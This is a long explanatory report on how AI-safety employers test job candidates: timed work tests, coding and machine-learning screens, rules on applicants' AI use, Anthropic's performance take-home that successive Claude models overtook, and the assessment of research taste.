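EAF gave research candidates one test with a two-hour limit and another with no limit. It leaned towards using only timed tests in future because it had seen little evidence that time pressure led to terrible submissions. It also realized that candidates had so much to do that they could only produce adequate work, and it considered setting less so that they could show excellence. 80,000 Hours' defence of timed tests seems stronger for grantmaking, where people often have to decide with incomplete information, than for research. Even a lighter two-hour task can't show who would find a much better answer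 in a month.

A high score can also reflect familiarity with a field's ideas rather than ability. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, 90% of the 58 applicants with the best test results had heard about the job through several sources in its existing networks. They may have been stronger candidates or already known the ideas behind the test. Muehlhauser didn't give the same percentage for all applicants, so it is unclear whether applicants from these networks did better than others, or why.

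Employers can reduce this advantage by giving every candidate the background information, as BlueDot did, or by trying the test on outsiders, since staff tend to underestimate how much their own knowledge helps them. It is fair to test for some familiarity. Coefficient Giving openly asks for it in its 2026 listing, and 80,000 Hours argues that small organizations need people who understand their work. But a fellowship for newcomers has less reason to reward familiarity than a funder that needs someone to start making grants immediately.

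Graders also disagree, especially about open-ended answers. A scoring guide helps, and so does a second grader. If two graders' scores correlate at 0.60, the average of their scores should correlate at about 0.75 with the average from another equally good pair. Adding a second grader doubles the grading time, so it makes most sense for candidates near the pass mark.

People who have taken similar tests before also have an advantage. Coefficient Giving sometimes reuses a test from year to year, although it may give repeat candidates a different one. The recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism suggests that organizations borrow each other's tests, which saves work but exposes more people to each test. Under this arrangement, candidates agree that the borrower may share their results with the lender if they later apply there, which could spare them from taking the test again.

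Kaplan-Moss argues that a test that depends on secrecy could be improved, because people can look things up in a real job. The invented test above has this weakness, since anyone who had heard about the adjustment would start with most of the answer. An open-ended strategy task would be harder to spoil but harder to grade consistently. Candidates can also learn the format, for example to state their confidence and explain what they left out. 80,000 Hours has published two of its retired tests, which gives newcomers some of the same practice.

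### How test scores compare with other measures

Work tests often rank candidates differently than their applications do. Hunt found that impressive résumés did "a surprisingly bad job" of predicting test performance. At Mieux Donner, scores on the written application and the practical tasks were almost uncorrelated. Giving What We Can, however, had the impression that résumé scores tracked test scores, with many exceptions.

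When test scores don't match the strength of applicants' résumés, employers tend to take this as a sign that the tests reveal ability that isn't visible in a résumé. They could be right, but very noisy grading would also produce a mismatch. Range restriction may contribute too, because these employers had usually screened out the weakest applications before the test.

EAF's data come from too few candidates to help much. *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round* reports that first-stage scores, which included a cognitive test, correlated with work test scores at −0.06 for research candidates and 0.57 for operations candidates. Only about nine research candidates had both scores, so the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6. The cognitive test alone correlated with the work tests at 0.39 for research and 0.58 for operations. Those two correlations would fit the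 idea that written tests partly measure general reasoning, but EAF couldn't say how well any of its measures tracked performance on the job.

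## How are coding and machine-learning skills tested?

Coding tests avoid some of the disagreements graders have over written answers, because a computer can run a candidate's program and check its output. Alignment organizations use four main formats and often combine them.

| Format | What the candidate does | What employers hope to measure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General coding screen | Writes programs alone against the clock; software scores them | Fast, correct programming | Readable code, knowledge of machine learning |
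| Live programming | Solves a problem while an interviewer watches | Reasoning, communication, use of hints | Work that takes more than an hour |
| Machine-learning task | Builds, repairs or runs part of a model | Practical knowledge of how models work and fail | Choice of research question |
| Job-based take-home | Does a small piece of realistic work alone | Ability to do the job | Teamwork, persistence over weeks |

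### General coding screens

The best-known general tests are short puzzles like those on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for interviews. In a simple one, the candidate might write a program to check whether any two numbers in a list of 100,000 add up to a given total. Trying every pair takes about five billion checks, which is too slow. The trick is to go through the list once, remembering each number and checking whether the other number needed to make the total has already appeared. Someone who knows the trick can write the program in a few minutes, while an equally good programmer who doesn't may get stuck.

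Candidates for alignment jobs describe screens that are often longer and depend less on tricks. CodeSignal, which sells tests to employers, sets out a 90-minute test in its *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021). The test has one project in four levels, each of which adds requirements to the code from the level before, and it excludes specialized algorithms. CodeSignal's *General Coding Framework* describes another format, with four separate questions.

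In the published example of the project test, candidates build a simplified file-hosting service. At level 1, the program must upload files, report their sizes and copy them. Level 2 adds a search that lists the ten largest files whose names start with given letters. At level 3, files can expire after a set time, and at level 4 the program must be able to restore everything to how it was at an earlier time. A candidate who stored only the current state of each file has to restructure the program at level 4, whereas one who kept a dated record of every change can work back through it. The test rewards good design indirectly, because a badly designed program takes longer to extend.

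Speed matters a lot. CodeSignal's time estimates for the four levels total 90 to 165 minutes, so only someone who matches the fastest estimate for every level would finish in the 90 minutes allowed. CodeSignal doesn't expect everyone to finish, but an employer that sets its pass mark near the maximum score is selecting largely for speed.

Anthropic's safety fellowship may have done this. Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025) collects anonymous reports from four candidates who took the screen. One wrote that, according to Anthropic's email, only completion, correctness and speed mattered, and clean code did not. Another was rejected after solving three of the four parts. None of the candidates received an offer, and they can't know exactly why. But a screen scored this way gives little evidence of whether a candidate can write the clean, reusable code that UK AISI asks for.

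METR lists a code screen without describing its content, and FAR.AI says only that its programming assessment lasts 72 minutes. In one undated report in Glassdoor's *FAR AI Interview*, a candidate describes filling in missing parts of a program that used depth-first search, a standard way of exploring a branching structure. The candidate thought FAR.AI had no tolerance for minor errors.

### Live programming

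In a live test, the interviewer can see how a candidate reaches an answer. Two candidates may write the same program, one by testing each part and the other by changing lines at random until it works. The interviewer can also add a requirement halfway through, or offer a hint and see what the candidate does with it.

According to one of the Glassdoor reports, people who passed the Anthropic fellowship's screen in 2025 then took a 55-minute coding challenge in basic Python, with no machine-learning libraries. For technical jobs in general, Anthropic lets candidates look things up but advises them to know basic syntax and standard libraries so that they don't use up their time searching.

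OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish company-wide interview guides that contain little about their safety teams. OpenAI's *Interview guide* mentions pair coding as one possible assessment. Its engineering interviewers look for good design, high-quality code, performance, test coverage and good communication. In its guide, Google DeepMind asks candidates to explain their reasoning aloud and promises to judge everyone on clearly defined criteria, which is part of what makes an interview structured, but it doesn't promise to ask everyone the same questions.

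Some good programmers do badly when someone is watching. Many engineers find coding at a whiteboard stressful and doubt that it predicts job performance, according to Holloway's *Technical Interview Formats*, a general hiring guide. Stress alone could hide ability that would show in normal work, though the engineers' doubts aren't evidence about whether the test is valid. Holloway suggests that employers could let candidates choose a format, but warns that they would then have to develop and grade several tests. They would also have to decide whether a good take-home should count as much as a good live interview.

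A live test can involve reviewing code rather than writing it. In Glassdoor's *Senior Research Engineer Interview* (2026), a candidate at FAR.AI describes reviewing reinforcement-learning code and talking the interviewer through it. (Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good actions.) The exercise tests whether someone can understand another person's work and find its mistakes, which researchers need to do whenever they build on an existing experiment.

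### Machine-learning tasks

Machine-learning code can run without errors and still give the wrong result. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. If a programmer forgets to shift the text by one position, for example, the model's input includes the word it is supposed to predict, and it learns to copy that word. Its error falls almost to zero, which a careless researcher might report as a success. A debugging task can include a mistake like this to test whether candidates become suspicious when a result looks too good.

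In May 2026, another FAR.AI candidate wrote on Glassdoor that they had to build a reinforcement-learning pipeline step by step on CodeSignal, and thought that speed mattered most. If this was the 72-minute assessment, FAR.AI was testing knowledge of machine learning at its first filter. The candidate had applied for a research scientist job. The same test would be a poor fit for FAR.AI's research engineering jobs, because FAR.AI encourages software engineers who are new to machine learning to apply for them.

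Anthropic's fellowship had a second 55-minute challenge in 2025, on prompting and building with language models in Colab, a programming notebook that runs in a web browser. A candidate quoted in Exponent's *Anthropic machine learning engineer interview* had a similar exercise, completing part of the code that runs a trained language model, and had no classic algorithms round. However, the blog post *I failed my Anthropic interview* describes an hour of live coding on a puzzle of medium LeetCode difficulty. The two candidates may have applied for different jobs or at different times, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic uses such puzzles.

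DeepMind's tests were more theoretical in 2022. Research engineering candidates for its alignment teams answered mostly factual and theoretical questions on mathematics, statistics and machine learning, and sometimes had to derive results. They also had a coding interview with no fixed pass mark. The Alignment Team was open to hiring someone who did rather badly at coding if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. It still wanted candidates to have some practical knowledge, because it didn't trust people to reason correctly about AI systems without understanding how those systems work in practice.

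### Take-homes built from the job

A take-home gives candidates time to understand a problem before they write any code. Apollo Research's take-home lasts two to two and a half hours and is closely tied to the job. In its 2025 listing for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo said its technical interviews would also resemble the job, with no LeetCode-style coding interviews. It suggested that candidates prepare by building tests of AI agents in Inspect, the software framework Apollo uses for its own evaluations.

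Other organizations give take-homes at different stages of hiring. UK AISI may include a take-home coding test among its one or two skills assessments, before most of the interviews. METR evaluates candidates mainly through work tests, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and generally pays for them. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives its take-home after three interviews, so only candidates it is seriously considering do the work. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* describes a paid task of five to ten hours, which staff grade anonymously. Over 1,000 candidates have completed a take-home that Anthropic uses to hire performance engineers, according to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*.

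The most detailed figures are for a five-hour research engineering test. Anthropic designed it, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, and Anthropic and OpenAI's joint stream at MATS used it in summer 2026. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* says the mentors wanted "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". A long engineering task should measure that ability better than a written test.

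According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the mentors reviewed about 600 applicants and sent the take-home test to roughly 80 to 112 of them. Of the 87 people with scores, six received offers. Those six averaged 31.8 points, while the 80 people the stream rejected after the test averaged 22.2. At least one stream, presumably a different one, ranked about 23 of those 80, so someone can fall short on a research engineering test and still appeal to other alignment researchers.

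The same 87 people had taken a CodeSignal test, and their scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.15. This could mean a general screen and a five-hour research task measure different skills. But the margin of error runs from −0.08 to 0.36, and range restriction could have lowered the correlation, since everyone in the sample had already passed several filters.

### The applied AI assessment at MATS

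MATS gave applicants CodeSignal's industry test in three earlier cohorts and a custom version called "MATS Chatbot Service" in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. A May 2026 MATS analysis recommended dropping CodeSignal scores or giving them less weight, because the scores hadn't correlated with mentors' ratings of fellows.

One applicant who won a place in the autumn 2026 cohort has described a different test, the "applied AI assessment". It lasted about an hour and a half, and only applicants to empirical research took it. Candidates mainly wrote evaluations of a language model's outputs, with an AI assistant to help. The applicant found the instructions confusing and the assistant useless, and spent much of the time struggling. They scored 435 out of 600, which seemed to be near the bottom of the scores other applicants posted online.

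People who post their scores have probably done well, so 435 may not have been as low as it looked. The applicant believed an essay was the main reason they got an interview. Their experience suggests a low score didn't automatically disqualify anyone, but it is weak evidence of how much weight MATS gave the test. Confusing instructions are a weakness because scores then depend partly on guessing what the designer meant.

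The subject is still much closer to safety work than file hosting is. Many alignment researchers spend their time measuring what models do. They often use a second language model as the grader and have to find out when it is wrong.

### An invented evaluation task

In this invented example, candidates have 90 minutes to measure how often a customer-service chatbot makes claims that its company's returns policy doesn't support. They get the policy, 300 of the chatbot's answers, and a language model they can use as a grader. Staff have already checked a random sample of 40 of these answers and found unsupported claims in 10.

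In the weak solution, the candidate has the grader rate each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and counts anything below 5 as a failure. The code is tidy and runs the first time, and the candidate reports a failure rate of 6%. But the grader's instructions leave out the policy, so it can only judge whether an answer sounds plausible. Whenever the grader replies with a sentence instead of a number, the program counts the answer as a pass. The candidate never compares the results with the 40 checked answers, which would have shown that the grader caught only two of the ten bad ones.

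The strong solution gives the grader the policy and asks it to quote the sentence that supports each claim. The candidate then tries it on the 40 checked answers. It flags eight of the ten bad ones and three of the 30 good ones, so it catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Among the other 260 answers it flags 65, or 25%. If p is the true share of bad answers, then

0.80 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.25, so p ≈ 0.21.

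The candidate reports a failure rate of about 21% but warns that it is rough, because the test included only ten bad answers and the grader's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The candidate also reads the three false alarms and finds that all three rely on a policy footnote that the program had accidentally cut off.

If staff checked the other 260 answers, an employer could score this task automatically by comparing each program's results with theirs. This would distinguish the two solutions, but it would give no credit for the warning or for tracking down the footnote. A human grader could reward both, but would need perhaps 20 minutes per candidate.

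The employer chose to measure unsupported claims and supplied the data, so even an excellent solution doesn't show whether the candidate can pick a question worth studying. It also doesn't show whether they can train a model, work in a large shared codebase, or keep a project going through weeks of disappointing results.

### The argument over general screens

General screens are attractive mainly because they are cheap, since software does the scoring. The software also scores every candidate by the same rules, regardless of where they studied.

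General tests matter to organizations that want people from outside the field. Anthropic says that its fellows don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and about half of its technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined. An employer that open is likely to need other evidence of ability. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, required a coding test from the company Triplebyte for one of its alignment bootcamps. In *Resources For the Redwood Research Triplebyte Test*, a web developer asks how to study for it. A general test gives someone in that position a chance to compete with applicants who have done research.

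General coding screens may favour people with software careers over people with research training. CodeSignal designed its industry test for senior software engineers, but Anthropic's fellowship also takes people from physics and mathematics. A physicist who writes short programs to analyse data may never have had to restructure a program as it grew. One fellowship candidate without a computer science background said on Glassdoor that the format was challenging.

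Practice can also raise scores without making anyone a better researcher. In January 2025, a fellowship candidate reported a task to design a file system in four parts, which sounds much like the file-hosting example that CodeSignal published in 2021. Anyone who had worked through that example would have had a head start. The candidate who wrote *I failed my Anthropic interview* later retook the company's coding screen and got through every stage in about 35 minutes. They thought they might have had a bad day the first time, but practice could explain the improvement equally well. Either way, one attempt was a poor guide to what this person could do.

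Practicing for a test is less of a problem when the test resembles the job. Applicants who follow Apollo's advice and build agent evaluations learn skills they can use even if Apollo rejects them, whereas memorizing puzzle tricks does little except improve their chances on similar puzzles. Google DeepMind's safety team doesn't use LeetCode-style puzzles in its screening interview either, and designs that interview so that heavy practice doesn't help.

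Another objection is that general screens leave out much of what makes research hard. The test's designer has already decided what the program should do and written the checks it must pass. A researcher usually has to do both, and may discover halfway through that the original question made no sense.

These objections apply more strongly to ranking candidates with a screen than to rejecting people who can't program. Someone who gets stuck at level 1 of the file-hosting task would probably struggle to build experiments, but whether a candidate reaches level 3 or level 4 in 90 minutes is much less informative about their research. A low pass mark followed by a short job-based task would keep much of the saving and reject fewer good researchers, although staff would have more take-homes to grade. Even a low pass mark is based on the assumption that researchers need to write code unaided, and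 Google DeepMind's safety team already allows coding agents in all its engineering interviews.

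## May candidates use AI, and what happens when AI can pass the test?

Google DeepMind's safety team lets candidates use AI more freely than some other employers, which forbid it in most tests and interviews. Others recommend using it.

These rules address two problems. Candidates may hand in work that a model did, in which case the employer learns little about them from the score. Even when candidates do the work themselves, the score is less useful if it measures something that people in the job now leave to AI, such as writing a short program by hand. A ban on AI solves only the first problem, and only if candidates obey it.

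### How Anthropic's rules have changed

In February 2025, 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* reported that applicants for almost all of Anthropic's nearly 150 advertised jobs had to agree not to use AI assistants during the application process. The exceptions were a few technical jobs, such as mobile product designer. Anthropic wanted to understand people's interest in the company "without mediation through an AI system" and to judge how well they communicated without help. It encouraged the people it hired to use AI in their work.

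404 Media pointed out that AI-written text had become nearly undetectable, so the ban depended on applicants' honesty. The ban was still in force in May, when Fortune (2025) reported that applicants also had to write 200 to 400 words on why they wanted to join Anthropic. An applicant who obeyed the ban and wrote clumsily was competing with people whose answers a chatbot had polished.

New guidance, dated 10 July 2025, replaced the ban with different rules for each stage. Anthropic now wants applicants to write the first draft of their CV and answers themselves. They may then use Claude to refine it, for example by asking how to convey the impact of a project they led. They may also use Claude to research the company and practise for interviews. In take-homes and live interviews, they must work without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

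Burleigh (2025) suggested in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* that Anthropic may have changed its mind because a ban is hard to police. Burleigh also thought it fairer to let candidates use Claude, since Anthropic uses it to write job descriptions and improve interview questions. These are the reporter's explanations, and Anthropic's head of talent said only that the company was experimenting and trying to be open about its approach.

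Anthropic promised to review the guidance regularly, but the general rules don't seem to have changed. The guidance was still dated 2025 in July 2026, and TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) described the same limits on take-homes and live interviews in late October.

One Anthropic team has dropped its coding interviews instead. Rieseberg (2026), in *Hunger beats tenure*, wrote that small coding challenges used to be a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams. He says Claude is now better at them, and his most effective engineers succeed however well they do on such tests. But Rieseberg has mostly observed people who got through Anthropic's hiring process, so range restriction could produce the same pattern even if the interviews were still useful. According to TechSpot, he has not settled on a replacement and for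 now looks through CVs and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. Candidates for other teams will probably still face a coding interview.

### Employers that encourage AI

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on understanding how AI models function internally, also runs a MATS stream. In summer 2025 he strongly recommended that applicants use language models for their research task, which took 12 to 20 hours. He wanted to know how well they would do as researchers with the tools they would really use. He suggested tools and supplied a large file of papers and documentation to give to a model. Applicants were still responsible for the quality of their code and writing, and Nanda warned that he would reject write-ups that read like careless AI output.

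Skill with AI can also be a qualification for the job. In its 2026 listing for the Control Red Team, UK AISI calls proficient use of coding tools and agents "highly desirable" but not essential. The team uses language models heavily to automate its attacks and analysis. Applicants may get help from AI, but their examples must be true and come from their own experience. UK AISI may withdraw an application that presents AI-generated ideas or experiences as the applicant's own.

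Google as a whole has moved in the same direction as its safety team. In 2026 it began letting candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews to test their "AI fluency", according to Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026). Google reasoned that interviews should resemble the job, since AI generates 75% of its new code and engineers review it. Huxiu said Anthropic, by contrast, bans AI from all five interview rounds.

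Anthropic's work has changed at least as much as Google's. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Hiring managers had started to put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation. The findings cover the whole company, not just its safety researchers, but they suggest that an interview without AI may increasingly test skills that matter less on the job.

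### The take-home that Claude kept beating

The best-documented case of AI overtaking a hiring test involves performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on specialized chips. They aren't alignment researchers, but their test had qualities that alignment employers also want: it resembled the job, a computer could score it, and even strong candidates couldn't finish everything.

In November 2023, Anthropic was buying chips faster than it could find engineers to use them well. Hume, a lead on the performance team, asked on Twitter for people to get in touch. More promising candidates replied than the team could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test to sort them.

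The test runs on a simulated chip that Hume invented for it. The chip can carry out several instructions in each clock cycle and apply one instruction to many numbers at once. In the original version, it could also divide work among several processor cores. Candidates got a slow program that did one thing at a time and had four hours to make it finish in as few cycles as possible. They could use AI, an exception to Anthropic's usual rule. Hume expected that AI would struggle to solve a long problem completely, so candidates would still have to show their own skill.

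A version that Anthropic later released illustrates the reasoning involved. The program has to look up 512 groups of eight values, and the chip can fetch only two values per cycle. Fetching all 4,096 values therefore takes at least 2,048 cycles, however a candidate arranges the other instructions. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post from February 2026, explains how to get around this limit. The values sit in a branching tree with only a few values near the top, so the program can fetch those once and then pick the right one by calculation. Doing this for 280 of the 512 groups leaves 1,856 fetches, which take 928 cycles.

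Anthropic has hired dozens of the 1,000 or more candidates who have taken the test. One person from the first batch scored far above everyone else and, soon after starting work, found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Anthropic was confident in hiring them because of their test results. Hume considers the test predictive, but gives examples rather than a correlation between scores and later performance.

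By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then did better than almost all candidates did in four hours. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the start of a second version of the test. The new version dropped the work on multiple cores, which Claude had already solved, and depended more on clever ideas than on the amount of code. Hume also cut the time limit from four hours to two because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which was delaying hiring by weeks.

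The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and then stopped, because it assumed it couldn't beat the limit on fetching data. Most people make the same mistake. When Hume told Claude what cycle count was possible, it found the trick. After two hours it matched the best score any candidate had achieved in that time, and that candidate had relied heavily on Claude 4.

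Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people were still useful in the real job, where they had AI. Other colleagues proposed passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, while Claude starts improving the program immediately. A candidate trying to direct Claude might never catch up, and the best strategy could be just to watch.

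Hume first tried a different problem from real work, rearranging data without several operations competing for the same part of the chip's memory. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the rearrangement in a way Hume hadn't thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule this out, but Claude still solved it when given longer to think. Many engineers have struggled with the same problem on other chips, so Claude had probably learned from their solutions.

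The third version is deliberately strange, with puzzles inspired by programming games from the studio Zachtronics. Candidates write programs from a tiny set of instructions, using as few instructions as possible. Hume left out the usual debugging tools, so candidates also have to judge whether building their own is worth the time. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still do better than Claude. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, but the test no longer looks much like the job, and Hume wrote that realistic tests may no longer be an option.

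### How later models do

Hume published this account on 21 January 2026, with the version of the original test that anyone can try. People still had an advantage when given unlimited time, and the fastest human solution was well ahead of Claude's best. Outsiders soon beat Opus 4.5 too. In *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), an engineer described reaching 1,218 cycles, compared with 1,363 for Claude's best run.

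Later models have closed most or all of that gap. The investment firm Paradigm hosts a public leaderboard for the test, and the firm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* gives results for several models. Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in a single four-hour attempt. The starting program takes 147,734 cycles, according to trirpi, an engineer who wrote a guide to the test.

| Solution | Time | Cycles | Source |
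|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session; about equal to the best human in 2 hours | Not given | 1,790 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's test setup | 2 hours | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same setup | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved setup | Many hours | 1,363 | Hume |
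| Outside engineer | Not given | 1,218 | *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 | Paradigm |

Each of Paradigm's figures comes from one run, and later models may have learned from solutions that people had been publishing since January. Fable 5 also may not have beaten the best human solution, since *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* described scores below 1,000 as possible in February. But an employer needs to know what a candidate can do in an afternoon, and Fable 5 took only four hours to write a program that uses 44% fewer cycles than the best one any candidate wrote in two.

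Hume's results for the puzzles stop at Opus 4.5, so they don't show whether the third version still works. Research on unfamiliar chips suggests that the puzzles' strangeness hinders AI for a while. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, Chun (2026) found that leading models write correct code for common chips but are far less accurate on chips they have rarely seen. Chun then had a group of AI agents repeatedly try designs on one such chip and keep the improvements. After 12 days, the agents' programs ran about nine times as fast as the official ones. A puzzle that automatically scores every attempt also lets an agent learn by trial and error, although a two-hour limit leaves less time for it.

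The strongest human experts still outperform AI on some tasks. In *KernelShift* (2026), agents tried to speed up small programs that experts had already worked on. Where the experts had achieved little, the agents' versions were typically six times as fast as the experts'. But the agents reached 57% to 69% of the experts' speed on programs that the experts had made 25 to 29 times faster than a basic version. This human advantage doesn't help much in designing a take-home, because few candidates could do comparable work in two hours on a problem they had never seen.

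### Catching people who break the rules

An employer that limits AI use has to identify applicants who break the rules. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS gave 393 applicants a written test of research taste and flagged 24 of them for misusing AI. The flagged applicants averaged 64.2 points, compared with 64.4 for the 55 people in the top tier and 53.2 for the next tier, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* The score alone couldn't distinguish the best candidates from people who had misused AI.

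Streams put only three of the 24 flagged applicants on their ranked lists, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top tier. Mentors did invite ten of the 24 to go further. MATS concluded that mentors discounted a high score when they had evidence of misuse. That seems likely, although the flagged applicants may also have had otherwise weaker applications.

Nobody knows how many applicants misused AI without MATS catching them. If it caught half, another 24 went unnoticed. If those 24 scored as well as the people it caught, they could make up a large part of the top tier, and honest applicants with good answers would then have lost places to them.

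Stricter detection can lead employers to accuse honest candidates. Suppose 400 people take a test and 40 of them have a model write their answers. A detector that catches 80% of those 40 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 32 people who cheated and 18 who didn't. More than a third of the accusations would be false, and the detector would still miss eight people who cheated. An employer can reduce the harm by questioning flagged candidates instead of rejecting them automatically.

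### Should employers ban AI?

The best argument for a ban is that AI hides the abilities an employer most needs to see. *Interviewing in the age of AI*, an essay from May 2026, distinguishes basic abilities that take years to build, such as reasoning and deep expertise, from skills that people can pick up quickly, such as using AI tools. If a model does most of the thinking in an interview, the employer learns more about the model than about the candidate, and may hire someone who can't tell when the model is wrong.

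The essay offers no data, and its author doubts that any company would agree to a proper experiment. The author may also underestimate how long people take to learn to work well with agents. But much of that skill is noticing errors and choosing what to try next, which the author would count as basic ability. So the disagreement with employers like Nanda is partly about how to observe the same ability.

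A ban on AI is reasonable in a live interview, where someone can check that the candidate is following it. For work done at home, it mostly restrains honest people. A ban can also be unfair to applicants who write in a second language, which is a good reason to let people polish their applications with AI, as Anthropic does. And if the job involves using coding agents all day, a test that forbids them resembles the job less each year.

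### Supervised tests

Many employers now supervise candidates during skills tests. The job site ZipRecruiter surveyed 1,500 employers in October 2026, and 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test as part of the initial application. About 70% had moved their tests to supervised or in-person sessions to prevent AI use, according to TechSpot.

Supervision makes a ban much easier to enforce, but someone has to be present, and candidates may have to travel or take time off work. It isn't practical for a research task like Nanda's, which would require supervising every applicant for 12 hours.

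A cheaper option is to let candidates do the task at home and then question them about it. *Interviewing in the age of AI* recommends following every take-home with a live session in which candidates explain their choices and deal with a changed requirement. A candidate who understands work that a model did could still pass, but that is acceptable for many jobs. However, if AI lets nearly everyone submit a good take-home, the test no longer reduces the number of people to interview, and employers would have to limit that number some other way.

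Employers can supervise candidates and still let them use AI. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, responded to Rieseberg that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents, because she learns more about their coding skills that way. The interviewer can see whether candidates check the agent's work and what they do when the agent makes a mistake.

### Tests that allow AI

Employers that allow AI don't have to catch candidates using it, and honest candidates aren't at a disadvantage. Allowing AI also makes the test more like the job. But some candidates may have better tools than others. In Paradigm's three-hour runs, GLM 5.2 produced a program that took 44% more cycles than the one from Claude Opus 4.8. If candidates depend heavily on their model, a gap that large could easily outweigh the difference in their abilities. Employers can avoid this by giving everyone the same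 model and usage limit, provided the model is good enough to be useful.

A harder problem is that AI can make candidates' results look alike. Suppose that without AI, differences in skill produce a standard deviation of 10 points in scores, and luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. Scores then correlate with skill at about 0.89. If candidates hand most of the work to a model, the standard deviation due to skill might fall to 3 points while the error stays the same, which would lower the correlation to about 0.51. A test that used to correlate with job performance at 0.33 would then correlate at only about 0.19.

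An employer that allows AI therefore has to assess what people still contribute. At Anthropic, performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that code is correct and simplifying what Claude writes. Hume says these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. The same is probably true of much alignment research, where a model can run an experiment before anyone has decided whether it answers the right question.

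A review exercise can test some of this in an hour. For example, an employer could give candidates the weak solution to the invented chatbot task, presented as an agent's finished report, and ask whether to believe its 6% failure rate. A good candidate should discover that the grader never saw the returns policy. A strong model might find the mistake too, so the employer would probably have to supervise the exercise.

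### Stranger or longer tasks

An employer using Hume's puzzles doesn't need to ban AI as long as people do better on them than models do. But the employer has to keep checking this, and each new model can force another redesign. Anthropic can try a new take-home on its unreleased models, but a small nonprofit can't, and may not notice for months that its test has stopped working. *Interviewing in the age of AI* calls trying to stay ahead of the models a lost battle for most companies.

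Strange tasks may also favour the wrong people. Someone who has spent hundreds of hours on programming games will probably do better on Hume's third version than an equally good engineer who hasn't. This could be a worse problem in alignment research, where such tasks may resemble the work even less.

Making a task longer used to be a good defence against AI use, but models can now keep making progress on a task for days. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested 18 models against the human record in a contest to train a small language model efficiently. Fable 5 had closed about 40% of the gap between the starting point and the record after one day and 82% after just under nine days, based on the figures in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The record-holders were still ahead, but an employer can hardly expect applicants to match a record or work unpaid for nine days.

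For most alignment organizations, the best compromise is probably a short supervised session in which all candidates use the same AI tools and have to explain and check the results. This format is enforceable and resembles the job more closely than a test that bans AI or a set of puzzles. An employer that also needs people who can reason without help could add a brief conversation without AI. None of these organizations has published evidence that one policy leads to better hires than another, so an employer that changes its rules should keep the old and new scores separate when it later compares them with job performance.

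## How is research judgement assessed?

If every candidate has an AI agent that can run experiments, assessment depends more on whether the candidate chooses experiments worth running. That choice takes research taste, which covers everything from picking a problem to deciding when to abandon it. Research taste is much harder to score than code.

### Why taste is hard to test

Researchers often learn within days whether an experiment was well designed, but they get feedback on their choice of problems only a few times a year, according to *Research Taste Exercises*. Even an interviewer with ten years' experience may therefore have seen only a few dozen of their own choices of problem succeed or fail.

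An assessor can get results sooner by choosing the problem in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models this way on eight research problems. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Taste was measured by efficiency, so a model that matched a human expert's score with half the experimental computing was rated as having twice the expert's taste. An employer could give candidates a similar exercise if it could afford the computing, but it still wouldn't learn whether they choose good problems.

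Most employers have to rely on assessors' opinions of ideas, but even experts may be bad at predicting which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 language-processing researchers which of two ideas from published papers had performed better. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill.

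The experts didn't agree much with each other either. They sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people voting by coin toss would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

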